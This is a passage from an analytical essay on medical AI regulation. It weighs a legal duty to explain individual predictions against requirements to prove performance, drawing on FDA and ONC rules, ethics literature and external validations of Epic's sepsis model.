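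Repeated measurements can also count as a pattern. Exempt software may use a single blood pressure reading, which is medical information, but the FDA treats hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as a pattern. It accepts that the two lie on a continuum, so manufacturers of software for hospital wards may find it hard to tell whether their inputs count as a pattern.

As a result, the fourth criterion is irrelevant to most of the AI products the FDA has authorised in recent years, since they are for radiology. This group includes most of the models whose workings are hardest to follow, and their manufacturers cannot avoid FDA review by explaining them.

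Software that analyzes medical images is excluded from the exemption even when a doctor can easily check its result. A radiologist can look at the part of an X-ray where the program has drawn a box around a supposed nodule and disagree, whereas a nurse has no comparable way to check a sepsis score of 30, which combines dozens of values. The X-ray program would still be a device, even for routine scans that nobody needs to read for a week. The FDA notes that it has regulated this kind of software as a device for many years, and the Cures Act did not change that.

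### What FDA review asks of a device

Most devices that need FDA review reach the market by one of three routes, none of which has a general requirement to explain individual outputs. Under the 510(k) procedure, which most AI devices use, the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo procedure is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices, requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

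The FDA's rules for particular types of device show what it requires instead. Section 892.2070 of its regulations covers software that marks suspected lung nodules on X-rays, among other products. The manufacturer must give the FDA a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. It must also present test results showing that people reading the images perform better with the device. The labelling must describe the intended patients and users, summarise the tests and warn of situations in which the device may fail.

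A radiologist therefore learns how well the product performed and when to be careful, but not necessarily why it marked a particular spot. The regulator receives a description of the algorithm, but that would not explain the mark either. In practice, this is close to the performance-first position, although a later section shows that the evidence behind cleared devices is often thinner than supporters of that position would want.

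The FDA has encouraged more openness without making explanations compulsory. In June 2024, it published transparency principles for machine-learning devices with Health Canada and Britain's MHRA. The three agencies define transparency as clear communication of information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic, by which they mean how the device reached an output. A manufacturer of a black-box model can therefore follow the principles by reporting everything except the logic.

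In January 2025 the FDA followed with draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering a product's whole life. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the product after sale. It includes an example model card that they could use in the labelling. The document was still a draft when the FDA revised its decision-support guidance a year later. Finalising it would settle what the FDA expects in an application but would not create a legal duty, since FDA guidance only makes recommendations.

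Manufacturers may still include a heat map or another explanation in a device, but no general FDA rule requires them to prove that it is faithful to the model. A reviewer could ask for evidence if a manufacturer made claims about the explanation. Lago and colleagues have worked on ways to evaluate such features in their FDA laboratory.

### Generative AI

Generative AI is harder to review this way because it produces new text or images rather than a fixed set of scores. Testers can check each output of a chest X-ray program that has ten, but a program that writes a full report can make an almost unlimited number of statements, including false ones that no tester thought to look for. It can also give different answers to the same question.

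On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and opened it to public comment. The agency is seeking views on how to assess risk, what to evaluate before a product goes on sale and how to monitor it afterwards (FDA, 2026). It acknowledges that generative devices may carry risks that other AI devices do not. Michelle Tarver, who heads its device centre, hopes the resulting approach could serve as a model for regulators elsewhere. A discussion paper imposes no duties, so generative devices remain under the existing device rules for now.

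Those rules already divide generative products on grounds that have little to do with explanations. The third row of the table above could describe a language model. If the model drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings, for the radiologist to revise and finalise, the FDA does not intend to regulate it as long as it meets the other criteria. A model that reads the scan itself is a device. The fourth criterion would apply to the drafting model, which can easily write a paragraph of reasons for its recommendation. Those reasons might satisfy a doctor, but the guidance gives no way to establish whether they reflect how the model produced the recommendation.

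### The rise and repeal of federal model cards

Federal rules on health-record software required more information about predictive models than the FDA did. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for this software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the main vendors have a strong reason to obtain it.

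ONC's HTI-1 rule, published on 9 January 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), required vendors from January 2025 to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied with certified software. These covered the tool's developers and funding, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

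The requirement covered a broad range of software. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) defines a predictive tool as one that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output. The definition includes language models and administrative tools, and it applies whether or not the FDA regards the software as a device. A sepsis model built into a vendor's own record system would have needed the 31 attributes in either case.

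The required disclosures still amounted only to a model card, which does not explain individual predictions, and the card could have important gaps. According to the regulation in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to indicate when information was unavailable for certain attributes. These included external validation, so a vendor could comply by stating that it had no information on how the model performed on outside patients. That statement would have warned a careful buyer, but the rule did not require proof that the model worked.

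ONC finalised the repeal in its HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives 28 December as the general effective date, so the requirement is still formally in force in early December. HTI-5 removes the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that this duty included monitoring for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change.

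ONC removed the model-card requirement even though it dropped many of its other proposed cuts. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that ONC originally planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, including the one that contained the model-card requirement. The department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion.

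According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three main reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the repeal. The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, welcomed several of the final rule's changes but did not mention model cards in its first statement.

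Most of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers, because the cards mainly served the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. This objection is persuasive, since a committee deciding whether to buy a model needs a description of its training data even if a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has little use for one. Low use at the bedside, particularly after less than two years, is weak evidence that the cards were useless. It does count against the hope, though, that the cards would help clinicians question individual predictions.

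Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, since software that meets the four criteria is not a device and gets no FDA review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the discrimination rule now sets a federal minimum for such tools. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It does not require the tools to be accurate. Hospitals will also find it harder to learn a tool's inputs without the source attributes.

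The gap is slightly narrower than Nonalgorithmic suggests, because the FDA's fourth criterion covers much of the same information. A vendor that wants its software to stay exempt therefore still has a reason to describe the data and the validation studies. But the vendor judges for itself whether its software meets the criterion, under guidance that is not binding. Hospitals that want all 31 attributes can demand them in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital system may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have no staff to review the information.

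### Reasons for insurance denials

American law requires more explanation when an insurer refuses to pay. Employer health plans must give members the specific reasons for a denial in language they can understand. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and several other types of insurer have also had to give doctors a specific reason for refusing prior authorisation, an insurer's advance approval of treatment. Medicare Advantage plans must consider each patient's circumstances and have a physician or another suitable professional review any denial made on medical grounds. California requires a similar human decision when insurers use AI. An insurer can usually satisfy these rules with a medical or contractual reason, such as missing evidence that the patient tried physiotherapy first, without disclosing how an algorithm scored the request. Such a reason may not show how often the algorithm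 is wrong. In Medicare's WISeR pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, Nonalgorithmic reports, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. That figure came from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

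## The case for a legal duty to explain

Supporters of a duty to explain think hospitals owe patients and doctors more than current law requires. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) call a system explainable if a person can reconstruct why it made a prediction. They judge decision support by four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They conclude that leaving out explanations threatens core values of medicine and may damage people's health.

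They make one exception where an explanation is impossible, and accept good performance instead. How many models qualify depends on what counts as an explanation. If it must be a complete and readable account of the model, every deep neural network would qualify, because nobody can give such an account of one. But SHAP and LIME produce some output for almost any model, so a regulator who accepted that output as an explanation would hardly ever need the exception.

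The World Health Organization (WHO) took a similar position in its 2021 guidance on AI for health, which includes ensuring transparency, explainability and intelligibility among its six principles. The guidance is one of many policy documents that call for explainability, as Ploug and Holm (2025) note in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*. WHO's 2023 guidance on regulation concentrates on matters such as documentation, validation and data quality. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle both text and images, keeps the six principles. None of these documents binds a government, and the explainability principle is too general to settle whether each prediction needs its own explanation.

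Supporters of a binding duty to explain make four arguments, based on consent, the ability to contest decisions, clinical responsibility and accountability. The arguments have different premises and support requiring different kinds of explanation.

### Informed consent

Patients can consent to a treatment only if they understand what it involves, what could go wrong and why the doctor proposes it. If the doctor proposes it partly because of a model's output, a patient who does not understand the output does not fully understand the proposal. Doctors must therefore be able to explain the output, and supporters of a legal duty want the law to ensure they can. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism" if accuracy takes the place of explanation, with the doctor following advice they cannot understand and the patient following the doctor.

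To show how much a patient has to understand, Amann and colleagues compare the software with an MRI scan. Patients do not need to know every detail of how a scanner works, but they must know the core principles and the risks. For decision support, doctors should at least be able to say what the model takes in, what it does, what it produces and how it learned from examples. This information describes the model as a whole and is the same for every patient, so a hospital could print it in a leaflet, even for a black box.

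"Why the doctor proposes it" is also usually a medical question. Ploug and Holm describe a patient who asks why the hospital used a contrast agent for an ultrasound scan. A professional might answer that contrast reflects sound waves strongly and so makes tissue with high blood flow look brighter. That is true, but the patient probably wanted to know whether someone suspects a particular disease, how much the contrast improves the diagnosis and whether it has side effects. Ploug and Holm draw on the philosopher John Passmore, who held that what counts as an explanation depends on what the person already knows and wants to know. A list of SHAP values would be a similarly poor answer for a patient who asks why they need an operation.

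Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy and adds a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist finds that neither the number nor the map provides an answer. Ankolekar does not ask for a better map, however. A useful explanation for patients would cover:

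- what the system recommends, and for which decision;
- how confident it is, and what that means in practice;
- its main limitations, such as poorer performance in some populations;
- the alternatives.

Hospitals could test such an explanation by checking whether patients can answer these questions after the appointment. More technical detail could do harm, because patients overloaded with information tend to defer to the doctor. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information.

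The consent argument does support explaining an individual prediction when that prediction is the only reason for a treatment. Suppose a model puts a healthy woman at high risk of a disease, and her doctor proposes preventive surgery purely because of the score. If she asks why she needs surgery, the doctor can answer only by explaining the score. An explanation that misrepresents how the model produced it could lead her to accept the operation for a false reason.

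### Contesting a diagnosis

Ploug and Holm argue that patients should have a right to contest an AI system's diagnosis because they suffer the consequences if it is wrong. Nobody can effectively dispute a diagnosis without knowing something about how it was reached, so the hospital has to provide that information. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) argues that explainability in diagnosis should mean "effective contestability". Patients would need information about the data the system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of labour between the system and the staff. A later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), derives 14 specific requirements from the right to contest.

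Suppose a program classifies a man's mole as harmless. He might object that it used a photograph from before the mole changed, that the developers tested it on few people with dark skin, that it misses one melanoma in ten, or that no dermatologist looked at the result. Any of these is a good reason to ask for a second look, and none requires an attribution for his prediction. Ploug and Holm accept that contestability requires less than some definitions of explainability, and see this as an advantage because manufacturers would not have to give up accuracy. Their proposed duty to inform patients is therefore compatible with black-box models.

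In their 2025 paper, Ploug and Holm go further and argue that current explanation methods often miss what patients want to know. A patient facing a major decision may want to know how certain the diagnosis is, which depends on the system's accuracy and on why the doctor relied on it. A patient surprised by a diagnosis may ask why they don't have the condition that a neighbour with the same symptoms has. Doctors typically reach a diagnosis by comparing possible explanations of the symptoms, so they can say why they rejected the neighbour's condition. Most AI systems make no such explicit comparison, and an attribution for one diagnosis does not show why the system did not choose another. A suspicious patient may want the case reviewed, perhaps through a second opinion. Ploug and Holm conclude that an explanation from one of these methods will only rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting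 a diagnosis.

They overstate the case when they describe the usual methods, including LIME, as accounts of how a system works in general. LIME and SHAP can both explain a single prediction. In one of their own examples, a patient learns that a certain feature is important for the diagnosis and knows that she never had the test that measures it. A faithful attribution for her own prediction could show her whether the missing value affected her result, though the hospital could find out more directly by having her take the test and running the model again.

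A right to contest also needs a procedure. Holm (2024) lists rights to know that AI was involved and how, to contest the result effectively, to get a second opinion and to refuse AI altogether. European law offers less. Ankolekar points out that human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

### Grounds for the doctor's decision

Doctors are accountable for their decisions even when software advised them. They therefore need grounds for each decision and a way to recognise when the advice does not fit the patient. A score alone provides neither, so supporters of a legal duty to explain conclude that the software must also provide reasons.

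Amann and colleagues compare this with laboratory medicine. Doctors routinely use laboratory tests because they know in general which biochemical reactions produce the results, even though they cannot explain any individual result. Amann and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of explanation. The first covers how a system reaches its conclusions in general, for example by ranking its most important inputs. The second covers which inputs mattered for one prediction. They think the first may be enough for some uses, depending on the risk, while others will need the second, which lets a doctor look for unusual patterns that suggest a false prediction.

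Of the four arguments, this one best supports attributions. Suppose a sepsis model that ignores medication raises an alert, and the attribution shows that a high white-cell count contributed most to the score. A doctor who knows that the patient takes steroids, which raise the count without any infection, can give the alert less weight. But if the attribution is wrong and the score really came from falling blood pressure, the doctor would be discounting a correct warning. The argument therefore supports a duty to provide faithful attributions, because a duty that could be met by any attribution, faithful or not, could make doctors' decisions worse. The clinician trials discussed later test whether explanations improve those decisions in practice.

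Some of clinicians' questions are about the whole model. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, an interview study, one clinician asked about a score's threshold: "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" Only the developers can answer that, by explaining how they weighed missed cases against false alarms. A record of good performance is also a reason to rely on a system. In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, Gerdes (2024) calls for both practical explanations, which need not be exhaustive, and thorough validation in real clinical settings.

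### Accountability after harm

When a patient is harmed, someone has to establish what went wrong and who is responsible. Software cannot be held responsible, and if nobody can tell how it produced its output, the blame may fall on the doctor who happened to use it, or on no one. Supporters of a legal duty to explain conclude that only explainable systems should influence care. Amann and colleagues cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and others, who expect contract and tort law to require explainability in practice, because doctors may have to use certain tools to avoid malpractice claims. Amann and colleagues leave the final answer to the courts.

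Investigators need records above all: the version of the model, the patient's data at the time, the output, what appeared on the screen and what the doctor did next. An expert with these records and access to the model can rerun the case, change the inputs and compare the results. This can take weeks, far longer than the minutes available to a doctor on the ward. In the earlier invented example, changing the ward code would reveal the shortcut, even if the hospital had produced no explanation at the time.

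An explanation that the doctor saw is evidence even if it misrepresents how the model reached its output. If a heat map highlighted a harmless rib and the doctor therefore dismissed a correct warning, a court would probably want to see the map before deciding whether the doctor acted reasonably. The map would be evidence about the doctor's conduct and the manufacturer's decision to supply it, but weak evidence of what the model computed.

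Accountability also depends on who has which duties. HTN reports that Britain's National Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state which risk controls each side is responsible for, so that frontline staff do not bear the full burden once a product is in use. It also wants patients to have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard, and neither proposal depends on explaining a prediction.

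### Whether doctors explain themselves any better

Critics object that nobody holds doctors to this standard. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of qualitative studies, one researcher describes clinicians as "black boxes too" who can hardly explain their diagnoses, and some clinicians agree. An experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and find the reasons afterwards. Those reasons may be no more faithful to the radiologist's actual thinking than a heat map is to a neural network's computation, so it looks unfair to demand faithful explanations only from software.

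Supporters can reply that a doctor's reasons can be useful without being faithful in that sense. If a radiologist says that a nodule has spiky edges, a colleague can look at the edges. The statement is about the patient, so it is true or false regardless of what first caught the radiologist's eye. The colleague can also ask further questions, and a professional body can discipline a doctor whose reasons prove unsound. A heat map only marks a region and doesn't identify what is wrong there.

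But this reply supports requiring medical reasons, which doctors can give whether or not they used software. A radiologist who looks at a nodule because a program marked it can still describe the nodule's edges. The law could require doctors to state such reasons without requiring anything of the model. The charge of unfairness also largely doesn't apply to Ploug and Holm's version of the duty, since a patient can reasonably ask a doctor what evidence a diagnosis rests on and how often such diagnoses are wrong.

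The case for explaining individual predictions is strongest when doctor and model disagree, as when a radiologist examines an area the program has flagged and sees nothing. Participants in the studies under review thought explanations mattered most in such disagreements, and clinicians were frustrated when they could not get one. One asked, "How does it know?" The program's track record is some help, as it is with a laboratory test, but it is an average and cannot show whether this patient is an exception, whereas a faithful explanation might. A plausible but false explanation could also do the most damage in these disagreements.

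### What the British consultation found

The National Commission invited evidence through an open online form from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), it received 761 responses, including a few by email. 511 respondents identified themselves as individuals and 238 as representatives of organisations. Anyone could respond and every question was optional, so the percentages describe only those who chose to answer and cannot be generalised to the British public or the medical profession.

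Overall, 71% of respondents disagreed that the current rules on transparency are sufficient. The figure was 83% among patients and the public, 66% among health professionals, 64% among healthcare providers and 54% in industry. On liability, 75% of patients and members of the public and 50% of professionals considered existing law unfit for AI, while 62% of industry respondents saw only gaps in it.

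These answers are weak support for a duty to explain each prediction, because the question used the word "transparency" without defining it. Respondents could have given the same answer whether they wanted to know when a hospital uses AI, to see published error rates, or to get a reason for every score. The written comments are a little more specific. Patients and professionals asked for clear explanations of outputs, while healthcare providers wanted more openness when they buy systems. One public body called for plain-English statements of intended use, data sources, performance and limitations, which amounts to a model card.

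Researchers also recruited 78 people, broadly reflecting the wider population, for workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff that informed the Commission's work. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that participants put accuracy first and saw human oversight as an important safeguard. They generally expected AI tools to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. By contrast, a survey by the research institute NatCen found that the British public preferred explainability to accuracy when asked to choose between them. But that survey was about AI in general, and people may judge a loan refusal differently from a cancer diagnosis.

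Support for a human check is more consistent across the surveys. NatCen found that 65% would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human, and 61% if they could get information on how it makes those decisions. When King's College London asked what should happen if an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, 55% wanted a second doctor to review the case before anyone made a decision, and 7% would follow the AI because it might be more accurate.

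## The case for requiring proof of performance instead

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Supporters of requiring proof of performance instead of explanations want regulators to treat prediction models the same way.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London set out this argument in 2019. Doctors used aspirin against pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and after half a century of using lithium they are still uncertain how it stabilises mood. Engineers can use theory to explain why a bridge will bear a load because they know almost all the relevant causes. Doctors know far less about the causes relevant to their work, so London thinks medicine must rely on testing.

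Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials proved them wrong. A trial of high-dose beta-carotene and vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer had to stop early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. If a regulator preferred a readable model to a more accurate black box, some patients would suffer missed diagnoses or needless tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients benefit from it.

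However, the history supports a weaker conclusion than London's. Doctors lacked a medical explanation of how lithium acts on the brain, whereas supporters of a duty to explain often want an explanation of the model. A faithful one could reveal that a risk score came from a ward code, and it would not be a theory of disease that might turn out to be false. London's article suggests, though, that such an explanation would still tell doctors little about what to do. For example, one model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission, but knowing this does not help a doctor keep the patient out of hospital.

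London would limit each model to the specific task for which it has passed tests. One pneumonia model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct under existing care, but using it to decide who needs intensive care would have been dangerous. London concludes that hospitals need to know which task a model performs accurately. Someone must first notice, however, that predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs intensive care.

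### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, criticise rules that would require post-hoc explanations before a product can be sold. They treat such an explanation as in effect a surrogate model, which cannot imitate the black box perfectly, since a perfect imitation could replace the black box. They call the result "ersatz understanding", in which users feel they know how the model works, although the reasons they have learned may have played no part in the prediction.

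They also warn that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation for almost the same image, and a doctor would not know which to believe. An approximate account of the model could also mislead investigators after an accident. They expect that a rule requiring every model to be explainable with reasonable fidelity would exclude models too complex to imitate well, which may be the most accurate ones for images or genetic data.

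These criticisms apply less well to SHAP and saliency maps, which later sections examine separately, because those methods do not always involve an imitation of the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve users' working knowledge of a model and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. A simplified metro map gets passengers to the right station because it was drawn from the actual lines, and the simplicity of an explanation is an advantage only if the explanation has been similarly checked against the model.

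*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) objects specifically to using current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. A developer looking for patterns across thousands of explanations can tolerate some that are wrong, but a doctor has one explanation for one patient and cannot tell whether the method has failed. The paper therefore recommends rigorous validation, on both the developer's own data and outside data, as a more direct way to achieve what people hope for from explanations.

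### When a reliable model deserves trust

If doctors cannot follow a model's reasoning, they need some other ground for believing its output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, find one in "computational reliabilism", the view that people may believe a result if the process that produced it usually gets such results right. Suppose a program calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing the next dose is correct if they have good evidence that the program is reliable, even if they cannot follow the calculation. That evidence can come from:

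- comparing the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- checking that the results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model;
- its record of successes and failures in earlier use;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools only shift the problem of trust from one program to another. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to believe that its explanation is correct, and a neat heat map is not enough. This is a good argument against accepting explanations without testing them. But researchers can test them, if only indirectly, so the need for evidence does not make explanations worthless. The argument also does not apply to a model that people can read directly, since it needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency, since they say that their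 view does not require it but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

They do not think a reliable prediction tells a doctor what to do. Suppose a dependable model predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first. The parents need to hear about these options and risks, which the doctor can explain without being able to explain the algorithm. This partly answers the informed consent argument, but not for a patient whose only reason for treatment is the score.

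### What manufacturers would have to prove

Supporters of proof of performance would replace the explanation requirement with several others that are also demanding. London wants developers to test models on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, and to find the conditions under which the models become inaccurate. Before hospitals use a model, a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, should compare it with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Babic and colleagues would require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They stress how well a device performs when its intended users operate it, because an accurate model can still fail if doctors ignore it or trust it too much.

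An overall result can hide poor performance in a particular group. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, propose three stages of evidence, with results for subgroups built in:

| Stage | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Before clearance | Tests on past data from diverse patients, with their demographic details reported |
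| Around clearance | Prospective studies of at least 500 people in normal clinical work |
| After clearance | Trials at several centres with at least 2,000 people, measuring patient outcomes and planned subgroups |

Testing would have to continue after release. Harvey (2026) notes in *Sharp focus* that a decline in accuracy can go unnoticed for months. Britain, the EU and the United States all shifted some of their oversight towards real-world use in 2026. Harvey thinks this will help only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

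Babic and colleagues make two concessions to the other positions. They would let users change the inputs and see how the output responds, which is close to what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. They would also require interpretable models where a prediction decides who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine. Patients competing for the machine are entitled to know the rules in advance, even if an interpretable model is somewhat less accurate.

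### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely on the FDA and other experts instead. Babic and colleagues think doctors could rely on medical AI in the same way. But this works only if the regulator has seen comparable evidence. A new drug needs substantial evidence of effectiveness, usually from large randomised trials, whereas most AI devices reach the American market by being equivalent to an earlier product.

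Three reviews have measured the difference. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials linked to each AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's public summaries for devices cleared up to July 2023. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered devices up to August 2024. A 2026 article, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, summarises their results.

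| Review | Devices | Prospective evidence | Randomised trials | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 34 devices linked to registered trials, 30 of the trials prospective | Not counted separately | 3 devices |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 8% of studies | 2% of studies | Not given in the summary |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 53 devices | 6 devices | 3 devices |

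These figures probably understate the evidence. All three reviews relied mainly on public records, and manufacturers may have submitted studies that the FDA did not publish. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance. Still, doctors can't use unpublished studies to judge whether a product works.

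Most existing trials measure diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. This was the main outcome in 28 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 60 of the 691 devices they reviewed, although the share rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards.

Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. Developers can validate software that measures an organ on a scan by showing that its measurements are accurate, as they would for a new laboratory instrument. Accuracy alone is much weaker evidence for a program that recommends treatment or decides which patients get urgent attention, because patients benefit only if the staff respond well. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage of trials may reflect device regulation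 in general.

It is less clear that missing studies lead to faulty products. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, against 2.6% of those with one. But they recalled products that combine software with hardware far more often than software alone, so part of the gap could come from the type of device. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated the one-year risk of recall for a typical combined device at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

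Software also differs from drugs in ways that better trials would not change. A tablet has the same contents in every hospital, but a model's performance depends on local equipment, record-keeping and patients. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Developers also update software so often that the version being tested may be obsolete before the trial ends. The comparison with drugs is therefore a good argument for demanding more evidence, but it does not justify trusting products already on sale as if they had passed drug trials.

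### The Epic Sepsis Model as a test case

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to Epic, the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

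The first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), appeared three years later. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the model caught 33% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis at the hospital's own alert threshold, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. That is about 840 stays with a correct alert, 1,700 missed cases and 6,100 false alarms.

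In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The researchers considered that definition too imprecise to be clinically useful. A rule that required only proof of performance could therefore have let the model through. To prevent this, the regulator would also have had to specify what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and require a test on patients from hospitals that had no part in building the model.

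The case supports testing over explanation in one respect, because outside researchers discovered how badly the model performed even though its weights were secret. A list of its inputs could have raised suspicion earlier, but could not have shown that the model would miss two-thirds of cases. Local testing also mattered. Tuttle and colleagues report that later studies of version 1 produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

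Version 2 followed in November 2022. According to Dutta and colleagues, it uses Sepsis-3, a consensus definition based on organ failure and suspected infection. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time the outside results broadly agreed with the company's.

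The new results exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study was also not designed to show whether version 2 saves lives. Wong and colleagues published it in February 2026, more than three years after version 2's release, and knew of no earlier external validation at several centres. More than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025. Publishing poor results does not by itself take a model out of use, so a requirement to prove performance also needs a regulator that can restrict or withdraw models.

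### Whether this prediction is one of the errors

A serious objection from supporters of a duty to explain is that a track record is only an average. If one alert in five is correct, the doctor still needs to know whether this alert is correct or a false alarm.

The sepsis model shows that an average can be of little use to the person responding to an alert. Wong and colleagues first counted a hospital stay as a success if the score passed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. By that measure, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. When they instead measured how often sepsis followed within four hours of a single score above the threshold, the figure fell to between 2% and 4%. The second figure is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears.

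The same objection applies to explanations, since a method that is usually faithful to the model may fail for a particular patient. Even a faithful attribution does not give the probability that the prediction is wrong.

Performance-first supporters can offer that probability instead. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's view that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population it learned from or gaps in its data. One way to meet part of this need is calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated risks match what happens: among patients to whom it gives a risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 have the condition. In symbols,

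P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p,

where S is the stated risk and Y equals 1 for patients with the condition. A doctor can act differently on a calibrated risk of 5% and one of 60% without knowing how the model arrived at either.

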